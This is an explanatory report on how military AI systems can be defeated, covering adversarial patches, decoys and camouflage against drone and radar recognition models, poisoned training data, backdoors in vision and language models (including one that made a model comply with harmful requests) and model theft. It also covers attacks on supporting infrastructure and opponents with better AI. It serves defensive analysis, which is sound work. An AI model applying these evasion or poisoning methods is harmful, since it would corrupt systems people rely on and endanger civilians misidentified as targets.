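# Three kinds of threat to military AI: attacks on the AI itself, attacks on what it depends on, and opponents with better AI

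## Military AI systems and the three kinds of threat to them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone footage, steer uncrewed craft, predict which engines will fail and draft advice for commanders. An enemy can defeat these systems in three broad ways. It can attack the AI itself, making it give wrong answers. It can attack the radios, computers, power supply or people the AI depends on, choosing among them by a method that targeting staffs call target systems analysis. The third way is peer overmatch, in which an opponent of comparable strength fields AI-enabled forces that outperform the friendly ones, even though the friendly AI is working exactly as its designers intended.

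### The parts of an AI-enabled system

An AI-enabled system is a military system in which an AI model performs at least one function, together with its sensors, data, computers, links and operators. The model is the trained component that turns inputs such as images or text into outputs such as labels, rankings or advice. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025), a maritime case study, distinguishes the model alone from the system, which also includes the steps that prepare the model's data and process its output. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, gives the example of an object-detection model inside a larger system that finds targets for a weapons platform and has many conventional parts.

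In this example, which is invented along with its numbers, a headquarters is hunting for mobile missile launchers. The launchers are trucks that hide under trees or in barns, drive out, fire and leave. The headquarters searches with drones, whose cameras are the sensors. A radio link carries the pictures to a data store, which also holds maps, earlier sightings and written reports from other units. A computer, which may be in the next tent or in a distant data centre, runs an image-recognition model that draws a box around each vehicle and gives each box a score. A second model, a language-model assistant, uses these detections and the written reports to produce a ranked list. It might put one vehicle first because a patrol heard heavy engines there the night before. An analyst looks at the pictures behind the top entries. An officer then orders a strike, sends a drone back for another look,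 or does nothing.

The assistant and the software around it form a decision-support system, which gathers information and recommends actions to a commander or staff. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military uses of AI, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) date such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Newer ones learn from data. One of their examples is MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. Its vision models detect and track vehicles, and other models extract intelligence from text. Palantir says users can also set automatic alerts and ask questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists tend to echo the company's marketing, so outsiders should be cautious in judging how well the product works in practice.

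*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that these systems rely partly on commercial models, and that Anthropic's language model Claude is reportedly part of another Palantir product, the Maven Smart System.

### Training a model and using it

The model learns from examples what a launcher looks like, whereas programmers wrote the rules for older military software. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing, states that AI-enabled systems "derive their logic from patterns and features within training data".

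To train the image-recognition model, developers collect many thousands of aerial photographs, and people label each vehicle in them as a launcher, a tank, an ordinary truck and so on. The model is a very long mathematical formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at more or less random values. Software feeds a photograph into the formula, which produces a score between 0 and 1 for each possible label. The software compares the scores with the human label, computes a single number for the size of the error, and works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that error. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After many repetitions, the scores are close to the human labels. The goal is for the scores to be right on new photographs too, which they will be if the original photographs were varied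 enough. Developers check this by testing the finished model on labelled photographs that they held back from training.

Language models learn from text by the same nudging. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions. A headquarters that uses a commercial assistant may have taken no part in either stage.

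In the simplest arrangement, the developers freeze the parameters after training and copy the model onto the headquarters' computer, where it scores new pictures. Someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.6, above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more launchers but also flags more ordinary trucks by mistake. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that many systems retrain periodically or learn continuously, so they can change after a unit has accepted them, and that a model's behaviour can also drift as conditions in the field move away from the training data.

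Training also sets the model's limits. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) mentions a vision model that learned mostly from desert terrain and may struggle in jungle. According to the National Academies, models cannot reliably detect that an input lies outside their training data, so the model scores a jungle picture like any other. Because this kind of failure can happen without an enemy, enemy action is harder to recognise.

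### What each kind of threat takes away

Suppose the day's pictures show 2,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. The model flags 50 vehicles, and 15 of them are launchers. Two standard measures of the result are recall, the share of real launchers that the model flagged (15 out of 20, or 75%), and precision, the share of flags that were correct (15 out of 50, or 30%). Plain accuracy, the share of all vehicles labeled correctly, is 98%, but a model that never flagged anything would score 99%, so accuracy is nearly useless for rare targets. The analyst throws out the 35 false alarms, and the officer has 15 launchers to act on.

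**An attack on the AI itself** is an action that makes the model give wrong, missing or revealing outputs while the rest of the system still runs. With wrong or missing outputs, the headquarters loses correct information. Suppose the launcher crews change the look of their vehicles so that the model now classifies nine of the 15 as ordinary trucks. The drones still send pictures and the model still draws boxes on them, but recall has dropped from 75% to 30%. If an enemy instead copies the model or extracts secrets by questioning it, the answers stay correct but confidentiality is lost. This still counts as an attack on the AI because the model is the target.

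**Target systems analysis** is the military method of studying an opponent's system as linked parts to choose which to attack. The threat is that an enemy will use this method on friendly AI, then attack the chosen parts with ordinary weapons, jamming or cyberattack. These attacks reduce the AI's availability. If jamming cuts off half the drones, the model still flags three of every four launchers in the pictures it receives, but it receives only half the pictures, so the headquarters finds seven or eight launchers instead of 15. If a missile destroys the only computer that runs the model, the model finds none.

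**Peer overmatch** removes a military's advantage over its opponent. In this case, all 15 correct flags arrive on time, but the headquarters needs 40 minutes to get from picture to strike. The opponent, whose own AI plans the launchers' movements, needs only 25 minutes to fire and leave, so the strikes land on empty ground. The friendly system's precision and recall are unchanged. Testing that system on its own could not reveal the problem, because the advantage also depends on the opponent's performance.

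Cyberattacks can fall under more than one heading. An intruder who alters the model's parameters or its training pictures is attacking the AI itself. An intruder who shuts down the server makes the AI unavailable, much as a missile would. The threats are grouped primarily by what the defender loses rather than by the tool the attacker uses. This is probably the sounder choice because the tools are converging. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, sees the distinction between cyber and conventional attack blurring as military networks come to depend on software-defined radios, commercial satellites and cloud-linked data centres.

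### Where the labels come from

"Attack on the AI itself" is a plain description of what researchers usually call "adversarial AI", meaning tricks that exploit weaknesses in a model, its data or its training. Military writers also use "counter-AI", a wider term for all measures meant to defeat an opponent's use of AI.

Target systems analysis is an established term in military targeting. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine on joint targeting, defines it in its glossary (as "target system analysis") as an examination of potential target systems, from all intelligence sources, to determine their relevance to the objectives, their military importance and their priority for attack. A target system is a group of related targets, and one of the publication's examples is a supply of petroleum, oils and lubricants. The doctrine applies the term to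 enemy systems, since it defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary. Using the term for a threat to one's own side reverses that perspective, on the reasonable assumption that the enemy's staff works in a similar way. The label is also slightly odd because it names the threat after the staff work that precedes an attack, although the missile or jammer does the damage.

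Overmatch means superior combat capability. TRADOC, the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, traced the idea to a lessons-learned effort at Joint Forces Command in 2005. Its Pamphlet 525-3-1 (2014) defines overmatch as the use of capabilities or unique tactics to prevent or limit opposing forces' use of their own equipment or tactics. The pamphlet treats overmatch as something the US Army should achieve and keep, but it is a threat when an opponent has it. The pamphlet also states that technology alone does not produce overmatch, which requires leadership, skilled soldiers, organisation and training as well. An opponent therefore does not have overmatch just because it has a better AI model.

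*A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security, predicts that combat between peers will be a collision of opposing "systems of systems", each trying to disrupt and destroy the other. In such a war, an AI-enabled system would face both deliberate attacks on its parts and a capable rival system.

No public document appears to use the three labels together. The division is a planner's scheme, not doctrine, and others divide the subject differently. Defense One (2025) reports, for example, that Chinese military writers divide counter-AI into operations against data, algorithms and computing power.

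### Warning signs, defenders and remedies

A headquarters that stops finding launchers has to work out why, and who should act depends on the cause. Lost availability is usually the easiest to notice, because feeds go blank, links drop, or the server stops responding. The staff may not know whether the cause is a jammer or a broken antenna, but they know that something is missing.

An attack on the AI itself can occur without any such signal. Decoys that fool the model produce extra false alarms that the analyst can see, but disguised launchers go unnoticed because nobody inspects the pictures that the model did not flag. The staff find out only by comparing the model's results with another source, such as a second type of sensor, a patrol's report, or a person's review of a sample of the discarded pictures. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute, which uses target identification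 to explain attacks on AI, concludes that a human must stay in the loop. That conclusion is sound but incomplete, because in this example a human who checks only the flagged pictures would catch the decoys and miss the disguised launchers.

With peer overmatch, the equipment works and the labels are correct, and the evidence is in the results. Strikes keep arriving late, and friendly guns come under fire sooner than they used to. One bad day proves little, so staff have to follow the trend and collect intelligence on how fast the other side is working.

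The three kinds of threat also call for different defenders, though the division is less neat than the scheme suggests. Even for attacks on the AI itself, the National Academies put ordinary cyber defenders ahead of machine-learning specialists, because the most likely risks come through cyber access to the AI's data, model or software. They add that attacks on the surrounding software and networks may be an even larger danger than the new AI-specific ones. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical trickery, provided the attacker already has access. In the launcher hunt, however, a crew can disguise a truck in a wood without any such access, and the National Academies accept that camouflage and deception can work even against a system with strong cyber defences.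 The headquarters therefore also needs people who know the model and its training data, and a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses before the enemy does.

Air-defence crews, signallers, network engineers and sometimes civilians, who may not think of themselves as defending anything, protect the availability of military AI. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers it plausible that adversaries will target the data centres that train and serve military AI, by physical strike, through cyberspace or space, or through the supply chain. It adds that information operations could stir up local resentment against the centres and the electricity and water projects they need. Commanders, trainers and the people who decide what to buy deal with overmatch, where an opponent has better AI.

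The *White paper* (2026) on transferring civilian research to defence calls for hardening components against spoofed sensors, decoys and biased training data throughout their life, from threat modelling during design to anomaly detection during use. For lost connections, it instead calls for fallback behaviour that designers specify in advance. This behaviour should be limited in scope, cautious by default, and ready to return control to the operator once the connection is back. For the headquarters, the fallback might be a smaller model on a local computer, or analysts going through the pictures by hand. Overmatch requires quicker decisions, different tactics or better forces.

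A remedy for one kind of threat can be useless against another. A spare radio link helps against jamming, but if the model has mislabeled a disguised launcher, the link will still transmit the wrong label. Retraining the model can reduce such errors but does nothing about jamming. Even if the headquarters did both successfully, it could still need 40 minutes to do what an opponent with better AI does in 25.

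## Deceiving a recognition model with altered objects and signals

An evasion attack is a change to an object or signal that makes a trained model misread it. The attacker doesn't alter the model's parameters or training data; tampering with the data is a different attack, called poisoning. In the launcher hunt, a crew alters its truck, and the headquarters' own drone photographs the altered truck and sends the image to the model.

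### How small changes add up

An evasion attack is training in reverse: it holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the error. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) give the standard formulation in *ARMOR*, a paper on protecting aerial detectors:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), choosing δ from Δ

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label, f is the model and L measures the error. The attacker's change to the picture is δ, which is limited to Δ, the set of changes the attacker can make. Without that limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the picture of the launcher with one of an empty field. Early research usually limited δ to changes too faint for a person to notice.

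A linear model shows why faint changes can be enough to deceive a recognition model. Suppose the model takes a picture of 10,000 pixels, multiplies each pixel's brightness (from 0 to 1) by a weight, and adds up the results. A standard formula converts this total into a score between 0 and 1. A picture of a launcher with a total of 2 scores 0.88, above the headquarters' threshold of 0.6. The weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0003 on average, but 10,000 of them lower it by 3. The total is now −1 and the score is 0.27, so the model no longer flags the launcher.

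Random noise of the same strength would barely change the total, because its increases and decreases would mostly cancel out. If all the weights were about the same size, noise would typically move the total by about 0.03, a hundredth as much as the calculated change. So a model can handle grainy pictures well and still fail when someone calculates a change to fool it.

Real recognition models respond roughly linearly to small changes in an image, although they are not linear overall, and software can calculate for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value increases the error. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the fast gradient sign method, which changes the pixels this way in one step.

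The same arithmetic explains how a sticker can fool a recognition model. An attacker who can alter only 500 of the 10,000 pixels, but by 0.6 each, also moves the total by 3. A person can easily see the change, but it covers only a twentieth of the picture. Researchers call such a pattern an adversarial patch.

### Making the change work outdoors

A launcher crew cannot edit the drone's pictures. It can only change the truck, without knowing the height, angle or light in which the drone will photograph it. The physical version of the attack therefore maximises the average error over many conditions:

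maximise the average over t of L(f(t(x, δ)), y)

Each t is one random combination of angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. The software pastes a trial pattern onto vehicles in many pictures, varies the conditions, averages the errors and adjusts the pattern. Researchers usually add penalties for colours a printer cannot reproduce and for detail too fine for the camera to capture.

This averaging weakens the attack a good deal. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this weakening on 24 simulated pictures of vehicles, using a model that labels every pixel. A printable decal fitted to a single picture made the model miss 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A printable decal that had to work on every vehicle, height and placement made it miss 3%, so it mostly hid only what it covered, as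 a tarpaulin would.

Distance also makes a decal less effective. In the simulation, one pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal was about 36 pixels wide. From ten times as far away, the same decal would be less than four pixels wide on the same camera, and nearly all its pattern would blur into a single colour. A longer lens would restore the detail, so the ground covered by each pixel matters more than the altitude.

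### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the model's error. One who can only submit queries can estimate this by making small changes to the image and comparing the model's outputs. An attacker with no access can train a substitute model and design the attack against that. The attack often works on the real model too, because models trained for the same task on similar images tend to rely on similar features.

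*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from the US research organisation RAND, measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. The researchers trained a simple model on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small everyday images, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. The model labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly.

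| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and model design | 10% |
| Model design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |
| Neither, with blurred substitute data | 20% |

Secrecy helped only a little, since even the least informed attacker left the model almost useless. Zhang and colleagues warn that the figures will differ for other models. The attacker here could also change every pixel, which a launcher crew cannot do.

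An enemy probably cannot query a headquarters' model directly, but it may guess which public model the developers started from or recover a crashed drone with model parameters on board. Model extraction, which copies a model by querying it, would also make a poorly informed attacker well informed.

### The RAND study of practicality

The RAND study set out to learn whether such attacks would be practical in war, and the table comes from its first part. In its scenario, the US military uses cameras, radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy asset. AI examines each stream of data, another system combines the detections, and people review the positives. The researchers assumed that the enemy would have to alter physical objects or transmissions to stay hidden, since an enemy already inside the American network could do far more damage by other means than by altering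 pixels.

For the camera test, researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They designed printed patches with complete knowledge of three detection models. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed versions had much less effect. At 100 feet they could make a model detect two objects instead of one Jeep, but above roughly that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. The test was flawed because none of the models had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the vehicle a building even without a patch.

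Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding something from high-flying surveillance aircraft could require patches the size of football fields, which rules out moving vehicles.

One experiment on intercepted communications compared a calculated attack with crude tampering. A speaker-identification model recognised 82% of Mandarin voice clips. A calculated, nearly inaudible disturbance reduced this to 70%, while plain static reduced it to 56%. Lowering the sampling rate, by an amount that listeners did not notice, reduced it to 32%. The calculated attack had targeted a transcription model rather than this one, so the comparison somewhat favours the crude methods. An enemy with basic equipment and little time would still reasonably start with them.

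The study concluded that attacks meant to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US military than academic papers suggest, because they demand a lot of knowledge and cheaper methods often work better. This conclusion is reasonably sound for calculated patterns, but it is less reassuring about the models themselves, since the cheaper methods deceive them too. The study also left out decoys, which may be easier for an attacker than hiding objects.

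### Camouflage, decoys and a cardboard box

A well-known example of a cheap method comes from Squad X, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme to give infantry squads better awareness of their surroundings. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) retells the story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot's sensor so that its model could learn to detect people. On the seventh day, they had to touch the robot without being detected. Phil Root of DARPA told Scharre that all eight went undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

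None of the Marines needed to know the model's parameters. They guessed correctly that it had learned what a walking person looks like and that they should look like something else. This is an anecdote about a model trained on six days of examples, though, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not represent what AI could do even in 2023. A current detector's training data probably includes many people in odd postures. The box is a harder problem because it hides the person from the camera. A system that reported any moving object would have detected it, and a microphone might have too, since Root could hear the two Marines giggling.

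Russian forces have tried similar improvisations in Ukraine. In 2023 they laid car tyres over the wings and bodies of parked bombers. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, US Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, confirmed that the purpose was to confuse missiles that compare a target with a stored image. The Defense Post quotes her as saying that many computer vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft covered this way. In 2026 Russian crews painted trucks in black-and-white stripes like the "dazzle" patterns on First World War ships. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reports that the stripes may hide vehicles from Ukrainian drones, but that AI experts expect any vivid pattern to stop working before long. That seems right, since striped trucks are easy to photograph and the photographs can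 be added to the training data. Neither case comes with a count of weapons that missed, so both are better evidence of what Russian units consider worth trying than of what works.

Patterns calculated to fool a detector need not look strange. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a paper from Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB presented at a military communications conference, used existing camouflage colours and let software choose only the arrangement of the patches. On computer-generated people, the best pattern lowered a detector's average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) from 0.70 to 0.26. The 0.70 was for a random arrangement of the same colours, so the drop came from the calculated arrangement rather than from wearing camouflage. Across other detectors in the same YOLO family, the average drop was 0.37 and the smallest was 0.18. Changing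 the colours removed most of the effect, which could be a problem for cloth that fades or gets muddy. The researchers did not print or wear the patterns.

Decoys instead add false alarms. In the launcher hunt, 15 of the model's 50 flags were correct. If the enemy sets out 100 inflatable launchers and the model flags 75 of them, the analyst has 125 flags to check and precision falls from 30% to 12%. The 15 real launchers are still on the list, but the analyst may not reach them before they drive off. Zhang and colleagues point out that enough false alarms could force a military to ignore its AI altogether. Making a decoy is also easier than hiding a truck, because the decoy can look exactly like what the model learned to flag.

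### Physical tests in 2026

Newer field tests suggest the RAND study's height limit was too low, though not by enough to overturn its conclusion. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, filmed cars from about 40 metres on a side street and from a drone at about 60 metres over a car park, in sun and shade. They put a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on each car's roof and had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3. On the street, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In the car park, it fell to 21%, 51% or 75% of normal, depending on the car and lighting.

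These figures measure drops in the model's confidence, not the share of cars it misses. A normal confidence of 0.95 would drop to 0.19 in the attacker's best case and 0.71 in the worst. With the headquarters' threshold of 0.6, the car would drop off the list in the first case, but the model would still flag it in the second.

In digital tests, strips laid on the ground around the car cut the model's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for roof patches. The strips did worse outdoors, probably because small placement errors matter more when the pattern is not attached to the vehicle.

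Some of the effect comes from just covering part of the car. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered average precision from 56% to 20%, and the calculated pattern lowered it to 6%. The calculated pattern cut confidence by 73%, compared with 29% for the random one. Woo and Lee don't report testing a random printed sheet in the field, so it is hard to say how much of the outdoor effect a plain sheet would have produced.

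Shrestha and colleagues compared calculated decals with ordinary decals of the same size in simulation. Against four object detectors, the calculated decals did only slightly better, succeeding 3% to 7% of the time, compared with 1% to 5% for the ordinary ones. The attack did better against the pixel-labelling model that they had full knowledge of. From almost directly overhead, it succeeded 69% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres but only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded at angles of more than 60 degrees from the vertical.

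They then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances scaled to match the simulation. The decal failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. If the true success rate were 13%, 21 failures in a row would happen about one time in 20, so this small test cannot rule out the 12% rate that the simulation predicted.

Higher success rates tend to come from easier conditions. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% against three families of AI models, using camouflage film wrapped around a 1:18 scale vehicle. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100%, but from a few pictures of 18-centimetre model vehicles, with the pattern projected onto them in near darkness. For clothing, *VFACamou* (2026) reports 40% to 96% depending on the detector,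 and its printed version also worked outdoors at varying distances and poses. A calculated pattern may therefore help a soldier close to a ground robot's camera more than it helps a truck seen from a drone.

### Infrared and radar

A pattern made for an ordinary camera does not necessarily work in infrared, so an attacker has to control heat as well as colour. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that a thermal camera records the heat a surface gives off rather than the light it reflects, so a printed texture may not show up at all.

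*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses materials to give one patch two patterns, one in visible colour and one in radiated heat. A surface radiates εσT⁴ of power per unit of area, where T is its absolute temperature, σ is a constant, and ε is its emissivity, a property of the material between 0 and 1. At the same temperature, a ceramic with an emissivity of 0.90 radiates six times as much as a polished metal with 0.15. Warmer weather makes both radiate more but doesn't change the ratio, so the heat pattern remains. Paint can set the visible colour separately. The paper tests this only in simulation, and its formula leaves out the heat that shiny metal reflects from its surroundings. *CDUPatch* (2025) has the same aim but uses a simpler method, based on how surfaces of different colours heat up differently.

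Attackers need other tools to fool models that read radar images. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds up an image from echoes collected along a flight path, works through cloud and in darkness, but people find its images hard to read, so militaries have a strong reason to use AI to read them. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates joined at right angles, sends a radar pulse straight back and appears as a bright spot in the image. Zhang and colleagues added simulated one-foot reflectors to vehicles in radar images, and a detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect.

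Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, calculated where to place reflectors when the attacker does not know the radar's viewing direction. When the attacker had four reflectors and full knowledge of the recognition model, the simulated attack succeeded 69.1% of the time. They note that nobody has yet physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar system. A transmitter can also add false objects to a radar image, but this deceives human analysts as well as the AI and is part of ordinary electronic warfare.

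### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to label them correctly. This usually makes the model worse on ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues cite losses of up to 20% in accuracy, and 36% in average precision for one method for object detectors. Adversarial training also needs a lot of labelled data, which is scarce for military targets.

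The paper's own method, ARMOR, needs fewer resources. It blacks out the background in training pictures and pastes random patches onto the vehicles, so that the model learns to recognise a partly covered car. With fewer than 1,000 training pictures, the detector's confidence on normal images stayed above 0.90, and its confidence under attack was up to 0.32 higher than with competing defences. Tests with printed patches also showed an improvement. However, the main experiments used a fixed camera over a street, where the view is much more predictable than a drone's.

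Retraining against a known trick can work very well. When Zhang and colleagues retrained their radar model on images with reflectors, its average precision recovered from 32% to 56%, almost the original level. But somebody has to notice the trick first. The team estimates that a software update takes hours and retraining personnel takes weeks, whereas the time to discovery depends on luck and how often people make spot checks. A launcher crew that changes its camouflage every few days could stay ahead of a headquarters that checks monthly.

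Two other defenses in the RAND study had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits. Scrambling the pixels before they reached the model made attacks much less effective but lowered accuracy by 20%. Dividing the training data among three models, to have spares if an enemy stole one, left each model weaker. Under an uninformed attack, they were 10% to 12% accurate, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

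Using several types of sensor is more promising, since a printed patch doesn't affect a radar. The difficulty is deciding what to do when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a radar each independently find 75% of launchers. If the headquarters acts only when both report a launcher, it finds 56%, and an enemy can hide a launcher by deceiving either sensor. If it acts when either reports one, it finds 94%, but it also gets both sensors' false alarms, and a decoy needs to deceive only one sensor.

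Sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues examine the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and laser ranging, and two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. An attacker using patches that work in both visible light and infrared would cause this kind of joint failure deliberately. Pairing a camera with a radar is therefore probably safer than pairing it with a thermal camera.

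Checks over time rely on the fact that a patch has to work continuously. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a patch with a 99% success rate would let a model identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in video, often enough to build up a track. That matches one failure per hundred frames at 30 frames a second. If the calculation treats each frame as an independent trial, it is too favorable to the defender, because consecutive frames show nearly the same patch from nearly the same angle, and the failures may cluster with long gaps between them. Woo and Lee recommend such checks but did not test them, and they cite earlier work on patches that disrupt tracking as well as detection.

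The software also has to keep an object's previous path when it reclassifies the object. In the 5.6 seconds before the Uber crash, the system changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times and discarded her previous path each time, so it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

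## Corrupting training data and stealing models

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from. Unlike an evasion attack, it puts the fault into the model itself. An enemy can also steal a model, or use it to learn secrets about its training data, without changing the model. These attacks can begin years before a war, at any stage from data collection to use in the field.

### Collecting the pictures

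The developers of the launcher model need many photographs of enemy launchers, and the enemy decides what its launchers look like. The Modern War Institute article describes how an enemy could exploit this without access to anyone's network. In peacetime, it paints a red star on the armoured vehicles that it expects foreign cameras to photograph, and the model learns that enemy vehicles have red stars. In wartime, the enemy sends out vehicles without stars to avoid detection, and it can paint stars on civilian vehicles so that the model classifies them as military.

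A simple model with invented numbers shows the effect. It gives every vehicle a starting total of −4, then adds 2 for the shape of a launcher, 1 for the similar shape of a large civilian truck, and 4 for the painted mark. It converts the total to a score as in the earlier pixel example, with the same threshold of 0.6.

| Vehicle | Total | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher with the mark | 2 | 0.88 | Yes |
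| Launcher without the mark | −2 | 0.12 | No |
| Large civilian truck with the mark | 1 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Large civilian truck without the mark | −3 | 0.05 | No |

Training gave the mark more weight than the shape because the mark was the better clue. It appeared on 95% of the launchers in the photographs and on no other vehicle. The developers' test would not reveal the problem, because the photographs they held back for it came from the same collection. About 95% of the launchers in those photographs would also have the mark, so the model would find them and its recall would look excellent. Recall would drop once the crews removed the paint.

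The red star is a thought experiment, and the trick would be hard to carry out. The enemy would have to mark nearly all its launchers for years, because the model would learn to rely on shape from photographs of unmarked ones, including any taken before the painting. The mark would also have to be large enough to see from the air, and an analyst may wonder why a whole fleet suddenly has it. But the same fault can arise by accident, for example if most of the photographs come from parades, so developers who find it may not know whether an enemy caused it.

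Language models' training data is easier to corrupt because developers collect much of it from the public web. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) points out that an attacker may only have to place corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. One of his examples is the Russian-linked Pravda Network, which has put manipulated content into open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia. A 2023 estimate suggests that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical public training collection.

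### Labelling and backdoors

An enemy can corrupt a model more precisely by changing the labels than by using paint, but needs an insider or a break-in to do it. The crudest method is to mislabel many pictures so that the model becomes worse at everything. If a labeller marks a third of the launchers as ordinary trucks, the model gives launchers lower scores and misses more of them. Developers with a reliable test set would notice this and investigate.

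A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a hidden behaviour, trained into a model, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* reproduces a well-known example from 2017, in which a model read ordinary stop signs correctly but mistook one with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. In the launcher hunt, a corrupt labeller could add pictures of launchers with a yellow square and label them as ordinary trucks. The model would still find launchers without the square, but years later it would leave launchers off the list if their crews had painted the square on them.

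Suppose the developers test this model on 10,000 pictures that include 100 launchers, none with the square. A clean model and the backdoored one each find 75 of them. Even if five of the launchers had the square and the backdoored model missed all five, its recall would fall only from 75% to about 71%, which is within the normal variation between one set of 100 launchers and another. Its accuracy across all 10,000 pictures would fall by about 0.04 percentage points. To find the backdoor, a tester would have to put the trigger on the vehicles, but only the attacker knows what the trigger is.

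The hard part of corrupting training data is getting access to it. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, thinks that using a compromised engineer inside the enemy's programme would be the method most likely to succeed, but also the most difficult and riskiest. Attackers might also gain access through outside contractors who write or label training examples, though researchers have studied this less than poisoning through the public web.

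### How much poison a model needs

A commercial language model learns from far more text than anyone can check. The sheer amount of text once seemed to offer some protection, because earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of it. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. As is normal practice, the larger models trained on more text, and at the standard amounts the largest had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

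The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They then gave the trained models ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the output, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

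The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor when the team gave existing models further training. In one test, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

However, the main backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, which a headquarters would notice immediately. An enemy would get more use from an assistant that quietly left one brigade's launchers off the ranked list, and the study doesn't show how many documents that would take. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as clean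 training continued. The study is a good reason to stop relying on the size of the training data for protection, but much weaker evidence that an enemy could control a military assistant.

### Updates, clean data and screening

Each time developers update a model with new sightings and corrections, an enemy gets another chance to poison the training data. It can use its own vehicles, since the headquarters' drones photograph them for the update. The German experiment suggests that an update can also weaken an old backdoor, so developers might hope that plenty of clean data will remove the effects of poisoning.

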